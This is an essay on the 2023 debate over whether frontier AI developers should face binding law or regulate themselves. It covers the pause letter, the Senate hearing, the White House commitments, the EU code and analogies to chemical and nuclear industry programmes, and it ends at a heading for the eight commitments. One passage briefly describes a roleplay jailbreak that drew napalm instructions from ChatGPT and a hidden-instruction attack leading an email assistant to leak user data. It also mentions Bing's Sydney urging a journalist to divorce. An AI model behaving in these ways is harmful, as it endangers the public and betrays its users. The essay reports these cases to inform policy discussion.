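# Mandatory Regulation or Industry Self-Regulation for Frontier AI: The 2023 Debate over Governments, Large Firms and Small Firms

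## What was in dispute in 2023

Frontier AI regulation means the laws, official oversight and industry rules that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models. It became widely debated in public in 2023. Governments, AI companies and scientists disagreed over whether developers of these models should be bound by law or regulate themselves, and those who wanted a law disagreed about what it should cover.

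The models were mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released one to the public in late 2022 as the chatbot ChatGPT. The first worries came from teachers and were about homework. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, an Associated Press article, that by spring the worries had spread to falsehoods, copyright and jobs. US agencies promised to use existing consumer protection and civil rights law against harmful AI products. Congress showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping new rules, while European lawmakers were already working on theirs.

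### The year in order

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, followed with an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, official tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

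By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI scientists whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the text, and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not cover other research or products already on the market. No leading lab announced a pause.

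On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that a government agency license the most powerful models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new AI regulator and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules where people had the most to lose. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter, supported a regulator and wanted independent scientists to examine models before their wide release.

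The White House then negotiated with AI companies, and on 21 July President Biden announced that seven had made voluntary commitments, including one to test their models before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September.

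Governments became more directly involved in the last months of the year. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI that included reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models. On 1 and 2 November the British government gathered ministers, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. On 8 December negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached political agreement on the AI Act, which covers both the uses of AI and general-purpose models.

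### Who the parties were

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The threshold therefore moves, and people in 2023 set it in different places. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July commitments, promises about particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. The document names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as the models to exceed. Read literally, those promises would not cover a new model exactly as strong as GPT-4. The pause letter also used GPT-4 as its threshold. The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring "more powerful" by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

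A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and a deployer builds it into a product or service. Altman gave the senators the example of Be My Eyes, a service for people with impaired vision that had built on GPT-4. OpenAI was the developer and Be My Eyes the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models through ChatGPT. The distinction matters because a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities but cannot foresee every use, while a deployer knows the use but may know very little about the model. Marcus complained at the hearing that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4, which would include small firms building on it.

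Only a few firms could train frontier models. In May, the White House invited the heads of four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation" to a meeting: Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight companies that signed voluntary commitments in September were in much more varied businesses, though they all made largely the same promises. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they included the smaller developers Cohere and Stability, the chip designer Nvidia and the business software company Salesforce.

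Open-source projects complicate any division of developers by size. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download and run. Strictly defined, open source also requires open code and enough information about the training data. Volunteers and university groups publish open-weight models, but so do large firms. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in the same week of July 2023 in which it signed the White House commitments. A developer cannot recall copies of weights it has published, which is a problem for any rule that relies on withdrawing a model later.

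Independent scientists could publish criticism, sign letters and testify, but they needed the developer's permission to examine a closed model before its release. Marcus wanted them to work with governments "to hold the company's feet to the fire".

Governments also consisted of separate bodies with different powers. In Washington alone, the White House could negotiate and issue orders to federal agencies, Congress could legislate, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies under a statute that long predates AI.

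### From promises to licences

"Regulation" and "self-regulation" each cover several arrangements, which differ in who writes the rule, who checks that a company follows it, and who punishes a breach.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or an industry body | The company or the industry body | The company or the industry body, if anyone |
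| Voluntary commitment negotiated with a government | The company and officials together | Mostly the company, with any outside testers it invites | Nobody directly; critics can embarrass the company |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, on subjects that the law names | A public authority, with help from outside readers of the published rules | A public authority or court |
| Statutory rules without a licence | Legislators or a regulator | A regulator, usually after the fact | A regulator or court |
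| Licensing | Legislators or a regulator | A regulator, before training or release | The regulator, which can refuse or withdraw permission |

IBM's ethics board, which Montgomery described to the senators, belongs in the top row because IBM set it up, staffs it, and decides what to do with its advice. In the bottom row, a company needs government approval before it can proceed.

Under enforced self-regulation, the law requires a company to write its own safety rules, publish them and keep to them, but does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. A company that ignores its own rules breaks the law, but one with weak rules may not, unless the statute also sets a minimum. The three lower rows all count as mandatory regulation in the sense that a public body or court can penalise a breach, but they differ greatly in how much of the rules' content they leave to the developer.

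The table is only a rough scale of strictness, because a licensing agency could require almost nothing and a cautious company could hold itself to stricter standards than any legislature would impose. It also doesn't show what each rule applies to. Use-based regulation applies to particular applications of AI, such as hiring or credit, rather than to the underlying model. Montgomery asked for this under the name "precision regulation", including mandatory impact assessments for high-risk uses. Such rules can carry heavy penalties, so her proposal was not simply a milder version of Altman's. Altman's licence would apply to a powerful model before anyone had used it, whereas Montgomery's rules would not cover the model's training. The two industry executives, testifying together, both asked Congress for legislation but disagreed about what it should regulate and whether it needed a new agency.

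### A broken promise as consumer deception

The July 2023 commitments were voluntary, but lawyers noticed within days that they might still be enforceable. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could enforce them through its ordinary power over false or misleading statements to consumers. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived the consumers who relied on it, even if it was free not to make the promise. Senior officials of all seven companies had affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites.

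The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two sets of voluntary principles for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Vague wording only partly protects a company, because the agency considers the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer. But Kelley Drye conceded that verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies some leeway, and that most of the agency's privacy cases had ended in settlements. The promises to test models and to report on their limits were the easiest for the agency to act on.

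Under this arrangement, the company still writes the rule by choosing what to promise. A public agency can check whether the company told the truth and punish it if it did not, but it cannot use this power to make a company promise anything or to strengthen a weak promise. The arrangement is therefore self-regulation with legal enforcement of the company's promises. Perversely, the companies that make the most specific promises face the most legal risk, so a careful lawyer might well advise them to say less.

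The FTC still uses this power. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026, under which AI companies that distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ends may be deceiving consumers. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). This is good evidence that consumer law can reach a frontier developer's conduct on safety. It is not yet evidence about the 2023 promises, because a subpoena only requests information and the agency declined to tell CBS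 News more about the probe.

### A voluntary code inside a statute

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the EU's code as "a voluntary tool". Independent experts drafted the code. The page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed, and PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reported in 2025 that it had declined to sign.

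Signing the code brings advantages that an ordinary pledge does not. The AI Act places duties on all developers of general-purpose models, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code line by line. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, adds that adherence may count as a mitigating factor when the Commission sets fines. These can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign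 Code of Practice*.

These advantages do not give signatories immunity. PYMNTS noted that signing does not create a "presumption of conformity", the legal term for treating a company as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Signatories may also withdraw at any time.

Whether a measure is voluntary or mandatory depends on what a company must still do if it refuses to sign. A developer that turned down the White House commitments in July 2023 would have had no obligations under them. A developer that turns down the EU code must still meet all of the Act's requirements and find another way to prove that it does, so the code is only a voluntary way of complying with mandatory rules.

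### Why few people stood at either pole

Neither Altman nor Montgomery told the senators that companies should simply regulate themselves. Altman called government intervention critical, and Montgomery asked for rules with mandatory assessments. One can doubt their motives, but Marcus's claim at the hearing that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us" was an unfair description of what they said in public that day. Advocates of binding rules also wanted companies to act voluntarily. Altman thought companies had responsibilities "no matter what Congress does", and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and wanted mandatory testing, told the industry that it did not have to wait for Congress. Even the pause letter began with a request for voluntary restraint and proposed government action only as a fallback.

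The White House's July text also combined voluntary commitments with plans for binding rules. Officials described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden presented the commitments as real and concrete, but said that managing the risk would take new laws and oversight. Paul Scharre, a researcher at a Washington think tank, similarly described them in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as a valuable first step, provided that they led to binding regulation.

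Many participants took middle positions for practical reasons. Legislation is slow, and Senator Dick Durbin remarked at the hearing that the Senate was created to slow things down. Nobody yet knew how to write a good test into law. The July text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and much of the relevant experience was inside the companies. Competition, however, was a reason to have common rules. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs' leaders would welcome a pause but felt pressure to keep up with their rivals. Voluntary commitments can take effect quickly and draw on what engineers know, but they are much less effective at restraining a company while a competitor races ahead.

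Most of the real disagreement was therefore about whether promises would lead to law or take its place. Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, described a precedent in a September speech giving his own views, *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023). He recalled that the agency had voted 3–2 in 2000 to ask Congress for an online privacy law, and that industry efforts at self-regulation then picked up. Less than eighteen months later the agency dropped the request, citing the industry's progress, and the efforts collapsed. By 2023 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. Levine thought self-regulation could work with clear aims, an independent body to run it and, above all, a legal framework with an outside enforcer, but he judged that AI lacked some of the key ingredients.

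His example is relevant to the July commitments because a promise that lasts "until regulation arrives" has no end date if regulation never arrives. But it is only one case, from another industry, and the EU did later legislate. In the United States, though, the government kept negotiating voluntary commitments after the administration that had called them a first step left office. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders signed a new self-regulatory accord at the White House in September 2026, one day before news of the FTC's investigation.

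## The argument for binding rules, premise by premise

People who wanted binding rules in 2023 rarely set out their case as a list, but most of them relied on the same five claims:

1. Frontier models can cause serious harm to people outside the transaction, meaning people who neither sell a model nor choose to use it.
2. Competition rewards developers that cut safety work.
3. Outsiders cannot verify a developer's assurances.
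4. Voluntary rules do not bind the unwilling.
5. Government can write and enforce rules that do more good than harm.

The first four claims together imply that self-regulation will leave some serious risks unmanaged. Someone can accept all four and still oppose a new law, because a bad law might do more harm than leaving those risks unmanaged. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth claim, which even supporters of regulation openly doubted.

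### Harm to outsiders

In Hendrix's transcript, Marcus gives the senators the example of a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the deal, so neither the seller nor the buyer has much reason to prevent it.

The case for special rules on frontier models rested on harms much larger than a false accusation, which defamation law might deal with. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the case at length. The white paper's 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert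 make a biological weapon. They did not think any model then in use had such abilities, but they worried about the next generation and described three problems that would make it hard to regulate.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that developers do not know everything a new model can do. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers had reported such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others disputed that the jumps were real. People also discover new abilities after a model is released. A follow-up article, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), gave the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Researchers had wide access to it for nine months before anyone discovered that it solved problems much better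 when told to think step by step. The model had not changed, so an inspector who had tested it without that instruction would have underestimated it.

Even when a developer knows about a dangerous ability, it may fail to stop people from using it, which is known as the deployment safety problem. In April 2023 a user asked ChatGPT to play their late grandmother telling a napalm recipe as a bedtime story, and it explained how to make napalm. Other attacks don't need the user's cooperation. An email assistant might read a message that looks harmless but contains hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. Sometimes the developer cannot tell good use from bad, since a company's newsletter and a propagandist's leaflet take the same writing skill.

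The proliferation problem is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost vastly less. Far more people could therefore misuse a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues concluded from the three problems together that rules had to cover a model's development as well as its later uses.

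Adam Thierer, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought this was mostly speculation. At a September webinar (transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023), he said that supporters of such rules were trading a hypothetical existential risk for a real one, sweeping government control of computing. He wanted the law to deal with actual harms. Some of the 2023 evidence was thin. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, told the same webinar about an MIT exercise in which students took about an hour to learn from chatbots how to design a harmful virus. He was describing it secondhand, and he did not say whether the students could have made the virus or found the same information elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues themselves count a model's ability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model.

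The reply to Thierer is that nobody can recall a leaked model, so a government that waits for proof of harm may get it too late to act. I find this a persuasive reason for testing and reporting, which cost fairly little and produce the missing evidence. It is a much weaker reason for withholding permission to build a model, and the white paper itself would have reserved licences for activities where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm.

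Evidence since 2023 has strengthened the first premise. In May 2025 the developer Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Still, in 2023 even the people asking for regulation thought that existing models fell short of the dangerous level, and by 2026 a leading developer could not rule out that its own models had reached it.

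### The race to the bottom

When companies said "trust us", Marcus asked why anyone should, given how much money was at stake. In Hendrix's transcript, he recalled that OpenAI had begun by promising to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. Seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft and caught up in a search engine battle that had pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products and give safety less weight. He was also alarmed by Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had urged a journalist to divorce. Companies had withdrawn two earlier chatbots, Tay and Galactica, after problems, but Microsoft kept Sydney on the market.

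Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave a version of the argument at the Brookings webinar that doesn't assume developers are greedy. He said they would all like to be more careful, but each reasons that slowing down alone would let someone less scrupulous take the lead. Some OpenAI employees who disliked the company's direction had left to found Anthropic, with a strong focus on safety. In his view, competition then led Anthropic to behave much as OpenAI did.

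A simple example with invented numbers shows the logic. Two firms share a market worth 10. If they take equal care, each earns 5. If only one skimps on testing, it releases its model first and earns 8, leaving 2 for its rival. Each firm that skimps also lowers both firms' expected earnings by 2, because it raises the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B skimps |
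|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **Firm A skimps** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If firm B tests fully, firm A gets 6 by skimping and 5 by testing fully. If B skimps, A gets 1 by skimping and 0 by testing fully. A therefore does better by skimping in either case, and so does B. Both skimp and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both tested fully. Suppose a law now imposes a fine of 2 on any firm that skimps. A firm that skimps then gets 4 if the other tests fully and −1 if the other skimps, so each does better by testing fully whatever the other does. Both firms should welcome this law, because each gets 5 instead of 1. The fine has to be larger if the regulator misses most offences. If it catches only one in four, the fine must be more than 4.

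This could explain why large AI companies were pleading with the Senate to regulate them, which Senator Durbin could not recall large companies ever doing before. Another possible explanation is that rules can hurt a firm's smaller rivals more than the firm itself.

The model is misleading if customers punish careless firms. Montgomery told the senators that trust was IBM's "license to operate". If a careless firm loses 2 in sales, its payoffs are the same as under the fine, and no law is needed. Reputation probably works this way for a bank that buys an IBM system and can see when it fails. It works much less well for the law professor, who was never a customer, or for a rare disaster that no customer has yet seen.

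It is also misleading because the firms meet only once, whereas real developers release one model after another. If a careful rival responds to skimping by skimping from then on, the offender gains 1 now and loses 4 in every later round. Even a firm that values each round only a quarter as much as the one before would do better to keep testing, if firms can see what their rivals are doing. Leaving out the public is a more serious flaw. If accidents hurt only outsiders, two firms that both skimp would still earn 5 each and have no reason to want a rule, however much the public needed one, so industry support is a poor measure of whether a rule is needed.

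Experience since 2023 partly supports the more hopeful view. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top". By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic's own stricter safeguards later proved affordable.

But Anthropic has since retreated from its earlier promise to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and gives "a collective action problem" as the reason. The policy's reasoning is that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases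 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

This is Hendrycks's argument, now made by Anthropic, the company he had used as an example. It strengthens the premise about competition, though a company has an interest in blaming its rivals when it loosens a promise, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The new policy also includes some commitments that apply only where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. That is a sensible strategy in the repeated game, but it requires some way of checking on the other developers.

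### Checking a developer's word

Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the 2023 white paper, thought that such checking had become harder. She told the Brookings audience that outsiders knew details of GPT-3, such as its size and training data, that they did not know about the largest models that followed. She believed this was the first technology in history that academic laboratories could neither reproduce nor test. Marcus had told the senators that if test questions were in a model's training data, a high score might only show that it had memorised the answers, and that outsiders could not tell without seeing the data.

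Thierer disagreed. He could think of no technology that people had studied more thoroughly before it was widely distributed, and he contrasted it with the internet, which lawmakers barely mentioned when they rewrote US telecommunications law in 1996. Lieu doubted that a government register of frontier models would add much, because very few companies could train one and their power use was conspicuous. Both points are fair, but neither quite answers Hadfield. Officials can know which companies are training large models without knowing what the models can do, and public discussion doesn't give anyone access to the evidence. When the moderator pressed Thierer on transparency, he accepted that some was practical, subject to limits for trade secrets and security.

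As worded, the premise is too strong. Outsiders cannot check because developers do not give them access, and developers could change that. Anthropic has begun to publish regular risk reports and has promised to show them to outside reviewers in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions. But it will choose the reviewers itself.

Developers may also be unable to verify their own assurances, a difficulty that received too little attention in 2023. Anthropic reported that the danger levels it had set in advance turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to establish for certain whether some models had crossed them. This is a good reason not to take a company's assurance at face value, and an equally good reason to doubt that a government inspector with full access would get a clear answer.

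### Developers and countries that refuse

Voluntary rules bind only the developers that accept them, and even a large developer may refuse, as Meta did when it declined to sign the EU code. Anderljung and colleagues valued self-regulation as a way to build expertise and test standards, but thought it would probably not be enough for frontier models. Anderljung and Korinek added that it would become less adequate as more developers entered the market and competition grew.

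The senators' main evidence was social media. Durbin said in Hendrix's transcript that when online platforms were new, the government's inclination had been to get out of the way. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Senator Lindsey Graham described how this could make a platform's voluntary promises unenforceable. A platform promises in its terms of use to prevent bullying, but nobody responds when a mother calls three times to report that other users are bullying her child. The child commits suicide, and the family cannot sue.

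Altman objected that AI was different from social media because a person using ChatGPT works alone and can check or change the text before anyone else sees it, whereas a social network spreads posts to other people. He also said that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection, and Marcus pointed out that generating content is fundamentally different from reproducing it. If they were right, AI developers already faced more legal risk in 2023 than the platforms had, although Marcus thought the law was unsettled.

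I think the comparison supports less than the senators wanted. It is good evidence that early choices about an industry are hard to undo. But Section 230 is itself a statute, and the harm Graham described came from Congress shielding companies from lawsuits. One could conclude that Congress should not do that again, which is roughly what Senator Josh Hawley proposed when he asked why people shouldn't just be able to sue. The history also counts against regulation by Congress, which by 2023 had failed for years to repair the damage.

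Thierer doubted the premise for another reason. He said at the Brookings webinar that technology companies make promises at the White House under threat, so the promises are "not really all that voluntary". That may well describe what happened in July 2023, but such a threat works only while companies believe it, and only on companies within the White House's reach.

Many developers are beyond that reach, and beyond the reach of American law too. Altman himself warned the senators that an agency might slow American industry and let China or another country make faster progress. Thierer made the case in more detail, noting that China had 227 of the world's 500 leading supercomputers and the United States had 118. He said the United Arab Emirates' newly released Falcon-180B had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most powerful open model. He thought treaties would not help, because the Soviet Union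 had signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then violated it.

Hendrycks replied that the supercomputer figures presumably counted machines built on ordinary processors. Frontier models need graphics chips, and American companies dominated that market while the US government had substantial influence over the supply chain. At the Senate hearing, Marcus had already distinguished research from mass release. A country could keep up in research and still require an outside review before a product reached a hundred million people. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying rules to the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based, since companies rarely want to give up a large market.

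These replies work well against the claim that rules are pointless, but less well against the claim that rules slow a country down. How much they slow it depends on the rule. A six-month pause could use up much of a narrow lead, while a duty to report test results would barely reduce it. The argument about chips also holds only as long as dangerous models need huge amounts of computing power, an assumption the white paper lists among its uncertainties. Anthropic observed that by February 2026 policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. This side of the debate has therefore gained political support, but that isn't evidence of how much safety rules would have slowed anyone down.

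### Whether government would do better

Some members of Congress doubted its ability to regulate AI well. In Hendrix's transcript, Durbin was not sure that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members did not understand AI and might still enthusiastically regulate it in ways that would hurt it. Lieu, one of the few members with a computer science degree, told the Brookings audience that a single bill on facial recognition had taken him more than two years.

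Lieu wanted Congress to delegate the regulation of AI to regulators, who could study it every day and correct a mistake without another act of Congress. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, accepted the idea but warned that companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies if those agencies lacked money and scientists. Delegation greatly reduces the problem of slowness, but the agency then needs the expertise that Congress lacks, and has to compete with AI companies for staff.

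The risk of regulating too early is a more difficult objection, and Anderljung and colleagues raised it against their own case. Premature rules could lock in immature ideas and burden the research that makes models safer. Anthropic's own rules show that this danger is real. By July 2026 the company had published nine versions of its policy in under three years, and it had given up on defining in advance the detailed safety levels at the centre of the first. A legislature that had copied those levels into a statute in 2023 would have had to keep amending it or enforce tests that Anthropic itself had abandoned. But the freedom to revise its policy also allowed Anthropic to drop a promise that had become inconvenient.

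Thierer wanted to rely on existing government instead. He counted 434 federal agencies and pointed to regulators already dealing with AI in medical devices, cars and drones. Hadfield agreed that existing law offered a lot, and she too thought it was too early for licensing. She wanted to begin with a register of the largest models, and Thierer said he could accept certain kinds of registration. They disagreed less in practice than his talk of an "all-out war on computation" suggests.

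Existing agencies do leave a gap, however. Anderljung and Korinek considered a case in which the Commerce Department learns that a developer is about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It was unclear what the government could do, if anything. The president's emergency powers or the FTC's authority over unfair practices might cover the case, but neither exists for that purpose. A medical regulator can keep a faulty device off the market, but no single agency is responsible for general-purpose models because they have many uses.

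The record since then is mixed. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that government action had been slow and that discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level in the United States. That weakens the fifth premise for Congress, which the 2023 witnesses were addressing. But California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These laws are largely a form of enforced self-regulation, which reduces the danger of locking a bad test into law. Anthropic says that companies' voluntary policies helped inform these laws. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended much the same sequence in 2023, with developers trying out safety practices first and governments later requiring the ones that worked.

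## Self-regulation and how its promises were kept

Letting developers try out safety practices before governments require them, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended, makes sense only if companies can do some things better than regulators, and there are good reasons to think they can. Engineers inside a company learn what a model can do months before outsiders see it. A company can rewrite a rule in a week, while a legislature may take years, and it can apply the same rule in every country where it operates without waiting for a treaty. Several companies can also try different tests at once, so lawmakers who later write a statute know which ones worked. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises voluntary promises but adds that companies under no legal duty can pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk.

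These are reasons to think that companies can regulate themselves well, but they don't show that companies will. Two older industries had strong reasons to regulate themselves, and they got very different results.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who did not live near a plant rarely distinguished one chemical company from another, so the worst firms' failures hurt every firm. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, required all of its roughly 180 members to join the programme.

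Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a firm for falling short.

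Scholars disagreed about whether self-regulation could work. Sceptics expected that dirty firms would join to hide among clean ones (adverse selection) and that members would sign the codes but skip the expensive work (moral hazard). Optimists thought executives would shame laggards at meetings, new norms would take hold, and firms would copy each other's better methods.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the business scholars King and Lenox tested these predictions on emissions data from thousands of firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and measured a firm's yearly improvement as the fall in its emissions from one year to the next, divided by the average of the two years. A firm that went from 100 units to 80 improved by 20/90, or about 22%. They also measured how each firm's performance changed relative to its sector.

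The firms that joined were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than was normal for their sectors. King and Lenox found that members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical model members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant in a model that can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

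The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among non-members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that outside pressure shifted to firms without the programme's label. If so, members were benefiting from the programme's reputation without doing the extra work.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, is the standard counterexample. Claims Journal (2010) recounts that the US nuclear industry formed it after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, on the advice of a panel President Carter had set up. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include engineers from other operators. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, operators help develop the standards, but INPO decides on them. If a plant does badly, INPO can take the matter to the company's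 board and press for new leadership or a shutdown. Its ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. When some members challenged INPO in its first five years, senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists five reasons for its success: the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability, and independence from both its members and the regulator. Ellis was not a neutral judge, but King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who also considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees pointed to conditions that Ellis's list leaves out. The industry had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla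 in the closet". INPO twice passed its own assessment of a member to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House AI commitments of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the rules | Management practices without set targets | Performance standards for plants | Broad promises, few of them measurable |
| Who checks | Each member checks itself | Visiting teams of staff and peers | Mostly each company itself |
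| Penalty | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure on the board, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | None in the commitments themselves |
| Regulator in the background | None with a role in the programme | One that can shut a plant | None for general-purpose AI |
| Competition among members | Strong | Weak | Strong |

AI companies in 2023 were few, like the nuclear operators, but in most other ways they were closer to the chemical firms. King and Lenox suggested that an industry programme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the firms who know enough to judge them. They were cautious about generalising from one programme, and Responsible Care later changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry had by then replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party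 verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to combine outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

INPO's admirers did not present it as a substitute for law either. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

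### The eight promises of July 2023

The White House commitments contain eight items, on product safety, the security of systems and public trust:

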